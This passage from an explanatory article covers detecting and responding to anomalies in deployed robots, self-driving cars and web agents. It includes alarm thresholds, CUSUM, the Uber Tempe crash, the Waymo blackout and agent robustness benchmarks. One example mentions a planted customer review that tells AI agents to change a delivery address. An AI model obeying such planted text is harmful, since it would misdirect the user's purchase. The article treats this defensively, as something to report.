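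The same reasoning gives a rule for the best threshold. Let π be the share of picks that are harmful, C_F the cost of a false alarm, and C_M the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that an alarm would have prevented minus the cost of stopping. Let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be the probability densities of score s among harmful and harmless picks. At that score, staying silent has an expected cost proportional to π f₁(s) C_M, and raising an alarm has one proportional to (1 − π) f₀(s) C_F. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

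f₁(s) / f₀(s) > (C_F / C_M) · (1 − π) / π.

If higher scores always make harm more likely, the best threshold is the score at which the two sides are equal. For example, suppose that harmless scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and harmful scores follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The left side is then exp(3s − 4.5). With one harmful pick in 10,000, the rule gives these thresholds:

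| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Harmful picks caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.04 | 49% | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.73 | 99% | 23% |

The robot, the boxes and the detector are the same in every row, but a change small enough to ignore in the first row may call for an alarm in the last. An engineer who sets the threshold at the 99th percentile has in effect chosen a cost ratio, probably without knowing its value.

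The rule is hard to apply because makers seldom know π for accidents that haven't happened yet, and because alarm fatigue makes each false alarm more harmful as false alarms accumulate. If the best threshold still disturbs 23% of normal picks, that mostly means the makers need a better detector.

### Adding up the evidence

A worn suction cup may produce pressure readings that are all slightly off, with none extreme enough to cross a threshold alone. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, adds up such deviations:

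S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m − k).

Here x_t is the latest reading, m is the normal mean, and k is the *slack*, an amount subtracted at every step so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The sum starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a level h.

With m = 10, k = 0.5 and h = 4, readings of 10.2, 11.5, 11.0, 11.8 and 12.0 give sums of 0, 1.0, 1.5, 2.8 and 4.3. The alarm comes at the fifth reading, when the sum first exceeds h. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't delay the alarm for a later fault.

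The survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) credits Lorden with proving that, as false alarms become very rare, no rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. That result assumes the designers know how the readings behave before and after the change.

SAS, a statistical software company, publishes tables of the average number of readings CUSUM takes to raise an alarm. This selection is for a test that detects only increases. Shifts, k and h are in standard deviations of a single reading, and the "no shift" column gives the average number of readings before a false alarm.

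| k | h | No shift | Shift of 0.25 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 737 | 84 | 29 | 11.4 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 335 | 77 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 931 | 142 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2,553 | 251 | 51 | 12.4 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 716 | 206 | 68 | 13.4 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

The top and bottom rows have almost the same rate of false alarms. With little slack (a small k), the test detects a shift of 0.5 in 29 readings instead of 68, but takes longer to detect a shift of 3. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommend setting k at half the shift you most want to catch.

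Raising the CUSUM level h from 4 to 6 with k = 0.5 makes false alarms nearly eight times rarer and delays the alarm for a shift of 1 by only four readings. In a comparison by JMP, another maker of statistical software, a threshold on single readings took 44 readings to detect a shift of 1, while CUSUM took about 10 and had fewer false alarms.

At ten readings a second, though, 2,553 readings last only a little over four minutes. By a standard approximation, one false alarm every eight hours requires an h of about 10.7, and the test then detects a shift of 1 in about 22 readings, or two seconds. This assumes that each reading varies independently of the last. Readings a tenth of a second apart seldom do, and similar errors push the sum up faster, so the makers should check h against their own recordings. They should also expect false alarms at irregular intervals. In an example from SigmaXL,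 which sells similar software, the average time to a false alarm was about 370 readings, but half of the false alarms came within 255.

Whether a delay is acceptable depends on how often readings arrive. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example with a delay of 60 readings, which is two months for daily readings and one second for a sensor that reports 60 times a second. CUSUM is also less suited to brief events, as Mittag and colleagues note, because a moderate deviation that lasts for one reading adds little to the sum. Detecting a hand that darts across the belt requires a separate threshold on single readings.

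### Tests with a stated tolerance

The slack k is only a rough tolerance, because a shift smaller than k still causes extra alarms even though the sum tends to fall. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a lasting shift of 0.25 triggers an alarm after 142 readings on average, compared with 931 when nothing has changed. If the tolerance table lists that shift as harmless, the extra alarms are false alarms. SigmaXL passes on advice from the statisticians Woodall and Faltin to choose a larger k, such as 0.9, so that the test responds to shifts of practical importance, but shifts smaller than the new k still cause extra alarms.

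Dette and Wied (2014), in *Detecting relevant changes in time series models*, put the tolerance into the hypothesis itself. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the mean before the change, μ₁, equals the mean after it, μ₂. Theirs starts from the assumption that

|μ₁ − μ₂| ≤ Δ,

where Δ is the largest change the user is willing to accept, and it raises an alarm only when the data contradict this. They cite an old objection by Berkson, from 1938: with enough data, any consistent test for a change will detect a change of any size, however tiny. A deployed robot collects data all day, so a test for any change at all will sooner or later object to something trivial.

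The test estimates when the change happened and how large it was, then raises an alarm if the square of the estimated size exceeds Δ² by more than a safety margin. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of readings.

A simpler version shows the effect. Suppose that a knock to the camera shifts the box robot's aim. Individual picks scatter by 10 mm, the makers tolerate a shift of 5 mm, and they compare the average position of n picks before the knock with that of n picks after it. At the usual 5% error rate, the two kinds of test raise an alarm when the measured shift exceeds these values:

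| Picks before and after | Test for any change | Test for a change over 5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 mm | 7.3 mm |
| 10,000 | 0.3 mm | 5.2 mm |

With more data, the ordinary test flags ever smaller shifts, while the tolerance test's limit approaches 5 mm. The drawback of the tolerance test is that it will usually miss a real 6 mm shift from only 100 picks.

Dette and Wied point out that users can swap the two hypotheses, so that they assume a relevant change until the data rule it out. With 100 picks, the makers could then declare the aim acceptable only if the measured shift was below about 2.7 mm. Between 2.7 and 7.3 mm the data are inconclusive, and the outcome depends on which assumption the makers started from. For a robot that works near people, it seems wiser to start by assuming that the shift is relevant.

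Dette and Wied's test examines a finished recording with a single change in it. Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes*, adapted the idea to live data with any number of changes:

1. Average a stretch of normal readings to get a fixed baseline.
2. As each new reading arrives, compare neighbouring stretches of many lengths to find out whether the level has just changed.
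3. Average the readings since the latest change.
4. Raise an alarm if this average differs from the baseline by more than Δ plus a margin for chance.

They tried the new test on the blood glucose of a volunteer with type 1 diabetes, measured about every five minutes over 50 hours, with 100 overnight readings as the baseline. Four standard tests, designed to detect a change of any size, raised alarms within 33 to 39 readings, or roughly three hours, while glucose was well inside the normal range of 4 to 12 mmol/L. The new test, with a tolerance of 4, raised no alarms. The largest deviation it could establish at any point was under 1.8.

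The test correctly raised no alarm, because the volunteer's insulin pump kept glucose from staying at dangerous levels, but this doesn't show that the test would detect a real emergency. The evidence on detection comes from simulations with a tolerance of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the largest shifts exceeded the tolerance by 1 to 2, the test detected them in 80% to 99% of runs. When they exceeded it by only 0.1 to 1, it detected them in 34% to 89%. False alarms generally stayed within the intended 5%, except in some settings with only 50 baseline readings. Because the test uses averages, it could miss a short, dangerous spike.

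### Slow drift

The fixed baseline matters most when a change is gradual. Suppose the robot's suction weakens by 0.1 kPa a day and the makers tolerate a loss of 3 kPa. Ignoring noise, a detector that compares each day's suction with the suction at installation will raise an alarm after about a month.

Now suppose the makers let the baseline update itself, so that the detector compares each day's suction with the average of the previous seven days. That average lags four days behind, so the measured loss is always 0.4 kPa. If the detector is a CUSUM for falling suction with a slack of 0.5 kPa, its sum never grows. After 100 days the suction has dropped by 10 kPa, but the detector has registered nothing unusual because the baseline fell along with the suction.

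Drift can do damage before anyone notices it. In simulations by Danesh and Fern, a slowly growing sensor error cut a lunar lander's average score from 213.5 to 129.3, while random noise that began at full strength only cut it to 185.8. Their detector applied CUSUM to its prediction errors so that small errors add up, as long as nobody retrains the prediction model on the drifting data.

Statisticians have methods for drift as well as for sudden steps. *Detecting Relevant Changes in the Mean of Nonstationary Processes* (Dette and Wu, 2019) presents a test of whether the mean ever differs from its initial value by more than a set amount. The software described in *Package ‘spc’* (Knoth, 2024) calculates how long CUSUM and similar tests take to respond when the mean drifts.

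A baseline that never changes is also a problem. If the warehouse replaces the pump with a weaker but adequate model, the detector will raise alarms until somebody resets the baseline. The makers could run two comparisons, one against last week to catch sudden faults and one against installation to enforce the tolerance. A person should check that the robot still works before approving any reset of the installation baseline.

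### Alarms for harm only

The makers care about failures, and even a well-chosen tolerance on suction or position is only a proxy for them. They could apply the same tests to failures directly. Suppose the robot normally drops 1% of its boxes, the makers tolerate 2%, and a fault raises the rate to 4%. A monitor on the drop rate could catch this fault while ignoring purple boxes and harmless drift.

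Detection would also be slow. A sequential test with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm while the drop rate stays at or below 2% needs about 580 picks on average to detect the rise to 4%. By then the robot will have dropped about 23 boxes. That may be acceptable for boxes of printer paper, but it would not be if each failure injured someone.

The alternative is to predict errors before they do harm. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied how to set thresholds for OMS monitors, which look for a model's errors. They tested 24 monitors on image classifiers against nine dangers like those Guérin and colleagues had used, and tuned each threshold on four sets of images.

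The best thresholds came from tuning on normal images combined with examples of the same danger the monitor would later face. Adding examples of eight other dangers made the results worse, because the scores spread too widely to pick a good threshold from them. For designers who don't know which danger to expect, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on normal images alone. This works because the classifiers misclassified between 7% and 27% of the normal images, which provided enough mistakes to tune on.

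Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds by the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting threshold rejected every image, because the base rate of errors in some of the tuning sets was so high that rejecting everything scored well. A better measure was the square root of the share of errors rejected times the share of correct answers accepted. It is zero for a monitor that rejects everything, and it gave more balanced results than the usual practice of accepting 95% of correct answers.

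For the box robot, this suggests tuning the threshold on ordinary failed lifts and adding staged faults only if they closely resemble the ones the makers expect. But these experiments used still images, so they don't show how early a robot's monitor would respond.

### One second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a feature called *action suppression*. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false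 alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and action suppression begins |
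| 0.2 | Suppression ends; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The system's braking limits added to the problem caused by the suppressed second. The system capped braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up to that level. If braking at 7 m/s² couldn't prevent a collision, the system was designed not to brake hard just to make the impact less severe. By a rough calculation, full braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the system recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph. With the limit on build-up, the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph.

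The system lost more time before it recognised the emergency. Whenever it reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, and it often treated her as stationary. This is like resetting a cumulative sum to zero every time the label changes. Four seconds of observations could have shown that something was moving into the car's path, even if the system couldn't tell whether it was a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian. Uber later changed the system to keep this record, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't avoid a collision.

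The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator being distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The operator had looked down for most of the last six seconds. The board calls this *automation complacency*, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. It differs from alarm fatigue because there had been few alarms. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had warned the operator that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. If the operator had responded at the same speed before the crash, an alert at the start of the one-second suppression period would have come too late.

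Under the cost rule, using a high threshold to suppress false alarms made some sense only while an attentive operator was ready to brake, because a miss by the system would then do little harm. But in the last half hour of driving, the operator had spent about a third of the time looking down.

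## Deciding what follows an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the response to it works. Uber's test car had a detector, a threshold and a person behind the wheel, but the person wasn't watching the road. Designers have five main options for the response, and they can combine them. For example, a robot can slow down while it waits for a person to answer.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | What it needs if the alarm is true |
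|---|---|---|
| Carry on and log | Storage, and someone's time to read the log | Harm that develops slowly enough for a person to read about it first |
| Adapt | Time spent relearning, and possibly worse work afterwards | A reliable signal of success, and mistakes cheap enough to learn from |
| Switch to a cautious policy | Slower work | A cautious policy that still works under the new conditions |
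| Stop | Lost time, and any danger the stop creates | Enough warning, and a safe place to stop |
| Ask a person | The person's attention, and the wait | Someone who is free, can tell what is wrong and answers in time |

Müller and colleagues mention several of these responses and suggest that researchers can study the response separately from detection. The two are harder to separate for anyone installing a robot, because the response determines which detector is worth having.

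### The same detectors with different responses

Suppose one pick in 1,000 is harmful and costs $500 if it isn't stopped. The box robot's makers can choose between two detectors. The sensitive one catches 95% of harmful picks and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. The strict one catches 60% of harmful picks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones.

Slowing down costs $0.10 per alarm and prevents 60% of the harm. Stopping for an inspection costs $10 and prevents all of it. If the robot is a mobile one that stops in an aisle full of forklifts, the stop still prevents the original harm, but it costs $200 on average in delays and collisions. With these invented figures, the net savings per 100,000 picks are:

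| Response | Sensitive detector (5,090 alarms) | Strict detector (160 alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | $28,000 | $18,000 |
| Stop in a safe place | −$3,400 | $28,400 |
| Stop in a forklift aisle | −$970,500 | −$2,000 |

The sensitive detector is the better choice if the robot responds to an alarm by slowing down, but it is worse than no detector if the robot stops. In the forklift aisle, even the strict detector does more harm than good.

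Applied to a single pick, the cost rule for thresholds is to respond when

p > c / (e · H),

where p is the probability that this pick is harmful, c is the cost of the response, e is the share of the harm it prevents, and H is the harm. Slowing down is worthwhile when the probability is above 1 in 3,000. A safe stop needs 1 in 50, and a stop in the forklift aisle needs 2 in 5.

The makers can also use both detectors. If the sensitive detector catches everything the strict one does, stopping for the strict detector's alarms and slowing down for the sensitive detector's other alarms saves about $38,400, more than any single choice of detector and response. Slowing down on every pick, with no detector, would save $20,000, which is more than slowing down only for the strict detector's alarms would save. When a response costs little enough, using it every time can save more than relying on a mediocre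 detector to trigger it.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

A cautious policy is most useful if engineers can prove that it works, which is rarely possible for a large neural network. In a *Simplex architecture*, a form of what engineers call run-time assurance, a learned policy does the normal work and a simpler, verified controller takes over when necessary:

1. Engineers prove that the simple controller can keep the system safe from any state in some set R.
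2. Before each action by the learned policy, a switch checks whether the system would still be in R afterwards.
3. If it would, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.
4. The learned policy gets control back only once the system is well inside R, so that control doesn't flip back and forth.

Suppose the box robot's arm is moving towards a barrier and the simple controller does nothing but brake. If the arm moves at speed v, brakes at rate a and goes a time t between checks, it needs a distance of

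v · t + v² / (2a)

to stop, assuming it doesn't speed up between checks. At 1 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds, that is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres. The switch therefore has to act before the arm is within 0.35 metres of the barrier.

The switch works regardless of why the arm is approaching the barrier, so it can prevent a collision caused by an anomaly that no detector recognises. But the proof assumes a particular braking rate. If a heavy box halves that rate, the arm needs 0.6 metres to stop, and a switch set for 0.35 metres acts too late. The robot therefore still needs a detector to check that the proof's assumptions hold. The proof also covers only collisions with the barrier, so the simple controller would still carry an open box to the pallet.

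### When stopping is unsafe

Braking is a good fallback for the arm because a stationary arm is usually harmless. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, and a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause an accident. Even the arm can be dangerous when it stops, for instance if cutting the power also releases the suction and drops a box on someone.

For automated vehicles, a safe end state is called a *minimal risk condition*. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the industry standard to set minimum requirements for one. Under the industry's classification, a level 4 system handles its own fallback, while a level 3 system relies on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car belongs in level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for remote help, or if it reaches a minimal risk condition. A car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in level 3.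 This distinction is sensible because a car that blocks a junction until someone responds has not dealt with the problem by itself.

### Learning after the alarm

Stopping or slowing down gives time to respond, but if the change is permanent, the robot eventually has to work under the new conditions. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, automated this adaptation. Their robots have a *world model*, a network that continually predicts the observations and rewards of the next 15 steps. If the average prediction error for either moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean, training starts again.

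The robot keeps operating during this training. Its new experience updates the world model, and the policy practises on situations that the model generates. The program excludes all data from before the change, since the old dynamics may no longer apply. Training ends when the errors and several internal measures of learning have stabilised.

| Robot | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker | One joint's gear ratio halved | Walked again within about 2 minutes of simulated time, but still tripped occasionally |
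| Simulated four-legged robot | Motors in one hind leg cut to a third of their speed | Gait stabilised after about 4 minutes on average; one run never settled and the program gave up |
| Real model car, 1:10 scale | Moved from simulation to a real track | Crashed at first; drove stably after about 8 minutes and matched its simulated reward after roughly 33 |
| The same car | Socks over the rear wheels | Lost about 20% of its reward, then learned to drive slightly slower within about 8 minutes |

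These recoveries are impressive, especially on the real car, but the method depends heavily on the reward. When the researchers put socks on the car's wheels, the error in predicting how fast it was turning peaked, but the average error across all measurements hardly changed. The drop in reward was much clearer. The car's reward was its speed minus a penalty for collisions. A warehouse robot may have no such signal, because it is harder to score whether each box arrived undamaged.

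All four changes were also sudden. A rolling mean can follow a slow drift, as the seven-day baseline did when suction fell, so the program might never start training.

Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that reinforcement learning has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. Crashes matter little for a model car but would rule out the method for a full-sized one. The researchers suggest adding a supervising controller, which could in theory prevent such mistakes. This would be a Simplex architecture in which the supervised policy is still learning.

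The socks also illustrate Müller and colleagues' warning about blind adaptation. After the second round of training, the car had learned to drive on slippery wheels, and the world model's losses had returned to their earlier levels, so they no longer marked the wheels as abnormal. If the cause had been a worn tyre, training would have silenced the alarm without fixing the tyre. This happens because the same world model guides the policy and serves as the detector, so adapting the policy to a change also stops the detector from flagging it.

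Müller and colleagues had in mind methods that adapt without reward. After deployment, one such method keeps training the agent's network on a made-up task, such as working out how far an image has been rotated. The agent gets better at processing the new images, but the task doesn't show whether the change that produced them was acceptable.

### Starting again from nothing

In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) take a more drastic approach. When their program detects a change, it discards everything the agent has learned and starts training again. They study simplified environments in which the rewards or the dynamics change abruptly at unknown times.

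Most of the time, an ordinary learning algorithm controls the agent. At intervals, the program inserts a *probing episode*, in which the agent takes random actions. The program uses the results only to detect changes, not to train the agent. For each combination of state, action and step, it keeps a history of the rewards and next states, and tests whether the average has shifted. Probing is necessary because a well-trained agent seldom takes actions with low estimated value, so a change in their results would rarely be detected otherwise.

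Gerogiannis and colleagues measure *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best policy for each episode. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, N changes and T episodes, they prove that regret grows roughly as

√(S · A · H³ · N · T).

They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Quadrupling the number of changes therefore roughly doubles the regret. The proof requires that changes be far enough apart to detect each one, and that random actions have a minimum chance of reaching every state.

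In tests on ten simulated environments of 50,000 episodes each, DARLING collected more reward than every competing method. MASTER, the leading earlier method of this kind, would have needed at least about 10¹⁹ episodes before its detector could trigger. The tests mostly violated the proof's assumptions, which suggests that DARLING is more widely useful than the theory guarantees.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from detection. In the fastest-changing tests, the environment changed every 76 episodes on average. For an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the paper's formula starts at about one probing episode in 2,600. Unless the test environments were far larger, many changes must have occurred between probes, so the underlying learning algorithm may account for much of the success.

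Random actions would also be unacceptable for a robot that lifts boxes near people. Its makers would do better to collect evidence for the detector separately from the experience that trains the policy. A warehouse could do this with a fixed test, such as having the robot lift the same reference box every morning.

A restart also empties the histories that DARLING's tests rely on, so the conditions that triggered the alarm become the new reference. If a failing motor causes the restart, later tests will compare the robot only with itself after the failure.

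### Before the baseline moves

Behdin and colleagues want deployed agents to keep learning, but they advise developers to monitor performance and safety constraints continuously and to keep a fallback policy ready. They also accept that a deteriorating sensor can corrupt the signal an agent learns from. Before the ride-sharing company Lyft introduced its self-updating system everywhere, it tested the system by switching between policies in live service and comparing the results.

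Both sides can therefore accept a compromise in which the policy adapts, within tested limits, but the reference for alarms stays fixed until a person approves a new one. For the model car, a frozen copy of the original world model would continue to report slippery wheels after the policy had learned to cope with them. Before anyone approves a new reference, the makers should have:

- the raw sensor readings from before and after the alarm, because a retrained network may process them differently;
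- working copies of the old policy and detector, so that they can undo the change;
- a cause that somebody has confirmed by inspection, such as a new pump or a worn tyre;
- results from rerunning the tolerance tests with the adapted system, including staged faults that the old detector caught;
- the name of the person who approved the change, and a date for reviewing it.

Changes inside the "ignore" column shouldn't need any of this. How far an agent should adapt in the meantime depends on whether help can reach it. In Domberg and Schildbach's comparison, an inspection robot with a damaged joint only has to relearn enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, while a rover on another planet has to keep trying to adapt.

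### The San Francisco power outage

Waiting for a mechanic works if one is available. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city while many of Waymo's driverless taxis were on the streets.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

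According to the company's testimony, reported in The Voice of San Francisco, the cars had few problems at first, but the requests overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports over 1,500 stalls lasting two minutes or more. Only about 60 of them required someone to go and retrieve the car.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo told a state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". SFCTA, the county transportation authority, later described at least three, in which the cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent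 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

### Alarms that arrive together

A confirmation check normally takes a few moments of one person's time, so under the cost rule it made sense for the cars to request one even when they were probably right. But the wait depends on how many other cars are making requests. Once the remote workers were busy, each request led to an unplanned stop at a junction, the worst response in the payoff table.

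Waymo (2026) gives its staffing as about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. Whether that is enough depends on whether the requests are independent. Suppose that each car needs an assistant 1% of the time. On average, 30 cars need help at once. If n cars each need help with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the number needing help is

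n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ].

With no correlation, the standard deviation is about 5.4, so 70 assistants are more than seven standard deviations above the average workload and would practically never be overwhelmed. With a correlation of only 0.01, the average workload is the same, but the standard deviation rises to about 30, so 70 assistants are 1.3 standard deviations above the average.

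Tests of one car at a time can measure how often a car asks for help at a dark signal, but not what happens when hundreds of cars reach dark signals together. The same applies to a warehouse with 50 box robots, where one delivery of damp cardboard could make all of them call the same supervisor.

Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might have required moving another first. This is difficult for a system that handles each car separately. Smith also suspects that companies in this industry manage their queues poorly, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

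Designers can plan for this by testing the whole fleet, with realistic staffing, against one cause that triggers alarms in many agents at once. They also need to decide what each agent does if nobody answers. A car could ask for help before it enters the junction, at a place where it can wait without blocking anyone, and pull over if it gets no answer within a set time. Assistants could deal first with cars that block emergency vehicles, and could apply one decision about dark traffic signals to every car in the area.

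More staff would help, but they also have to give the right answers. Every company in an inquiry by Senator Markey's office (2026) said its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote workers. The senator's office doubts this because of a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car.

### What changed in 2026

Waymo updated its whole fleet so that cars receive information about regional outages and cross dark signals more decisively. In terms of the tolerance table, this moved dark signals during a known outage some way from "report" towards "carry on". People changed the baseline here after reviewing what happened, rather than a car changing it by itself. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents and created a system for prioritising problems. KQED reports that the company gave no figure for the extra staff and would not commit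 to connecting its software to the city's warnings to avoid an area.

California now requires some of this. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds, direct their cars to leave a restricted emergency zone within two minutes of an order, and report immobilised vehicles. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

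Three days later, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The incident shows that fixing one shared cause of failure leaves others. It doesn't show that the update for power outages failed, since the traffic lights weren't the problem. The city's mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

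In August, state regulators still allowed Waymo to expand to more of California, including Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In November, the state ordered Waymo's cars off California freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The state in effect responded to an alarm by narrowing the cars' operational design domain.

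## Language-model agents that use websites and tools

An agent that uses websites and tools is a language model running in a loop. At each step it receives a page or the output of a *tool*, such as a database query, and chooses the next click, query or message. California could order Waymo's cars off the freeways because freeways are easy to identify. Nobody can set such a clear limit for an agent that shops, fills in forms and sends messages across the web, where any site may redesign its pages overnight. Although the agent's designers can't list every condition it will meet, they can often specify what must be true when it finishes.

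### Ordering twenty lamps

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy 20 more of the desk lamps the office bought in March, from the same supplier, for at most $900. Before the agent opens the shop, it can write down the intended outcome:

- The supplier has exactly one new order, for 20 lamps of the March model.
- The total is at most $900.
- The lamps go to the office, and the money goes to the account on earlier invoices.
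- Nothing else in the office's accounts has changed.

A change to the website is then small if it doesn't affect any line of this list. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) scores agents in a similar way. For example, if the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, the agent can take any route as long as it updates those five messages and leaves all the others alone.

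The changes the agent meets fall into three groups, much like the columns of the box robot's tolerance table:

| Response | What the agent meets | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The "Basket" button has moved and now reads "Cart"; a banner advertises a sale | Carries on |
| Handle and mention | The stock page times out; the file with the March order is missing | Reloads the page; finds the product number in the confirmation email; mentions both when it reports back |
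| Report before acting | The supplier's bank account is new; the product page gives $40 per lamp but the checkout total is $1,150; a customer review tells AI agents to change the delivery address | Stops before paying and shows the manager the problem |

A new account number changes only a few digits on the screen, but it can matter more than a harmless banner that covers a third of it. The right response also depends on which step the agent is on. Reloading the stock page after a timeout is safe, but if the payment page times out, the first payment may have gone through, and a second click could place the order twice. The agent should check the order history before it tries again.

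Like the tolerance table, the outcome list has gaps. Refurbished lamps would satisfy every line, but the manager would probably want to know they were refurbished. A language model has an advantage over the detectors in robots because it can infer from the request what the manager is likely to care about, though the experiments suggest that agents often fail to do this.

### Moved buttons, pop-ups and changed clicks

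Agents are less robust to harmless changes than they should be. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, built ten websites with 149 tasks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They scored the share of checkpoints each agent passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field. These are averages over the eight models:

| Condition | Average score |
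|---|---|
| Unmodified site | 54% |
| Redundant or misleading code behind the page | 50% |
| Resized, rotated or shifted elements | 46% |
| Actions that fail at random, 35% of the time | 46% |
| Pop-up windows | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no explanation | 26% |

Graduate students in computer science scored 100% in every condition. The double click reduced the agents' performance most. It is the closest change here to a dynamics change, because the page looks the same but responds differently. A single click selected an item without opening it, so the agents could have inferred that their usual action no longer worked. Without the explanation, the agents used an average of 91 of their 100 allowed steps, while people needed about eight.

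Earlier tests found similar problems in weaker models. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers seven kinds of everyday trouble, including advertisements, login pages and lost connections. UI-TARS, a model trained to operate screens, completed 21.6% of ordinary tasks and 4.7% of those with trouble. When one site unexpectedly displayed a login page, the model chose to click the site's name, which would have kept bringing the login page back. GPT-4o completed almost no tasks of either kind, mainly because it couldn't find the right spot on the screen, so its score is little evidence of how good its judgement is. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also reports substantial drops in performance on Android phones when permission requests, battery warnings and update notices appeared.

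*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identified two reasoning mistakes behind such failures. When something else closed a window, the agent often attributed the change to its own last action. Agents also assumed that the computer was working at the start, and kept clicking when it had no network connection. The researchers added an "onlooker", a second model that describes each change on the screen and checks the starting conditions against a supplied list of known errors. The onlooker and further training together raised the success rate from 10.3% to 21.5% when pop-ups appeared, and from 10.5% to 20.2% when the computer required a login. The onlooker may still miss starting errors that are not on the list.

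### Failures with and without an error message

Agents usually notice when a tool returns an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek, and made one tool call go wrong in most of them. Another model, which was not told which results were faulty, judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible but wrong value, and 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked properly. Because of these false alarms, the 58.8% overstates how well agents detect wrong values.

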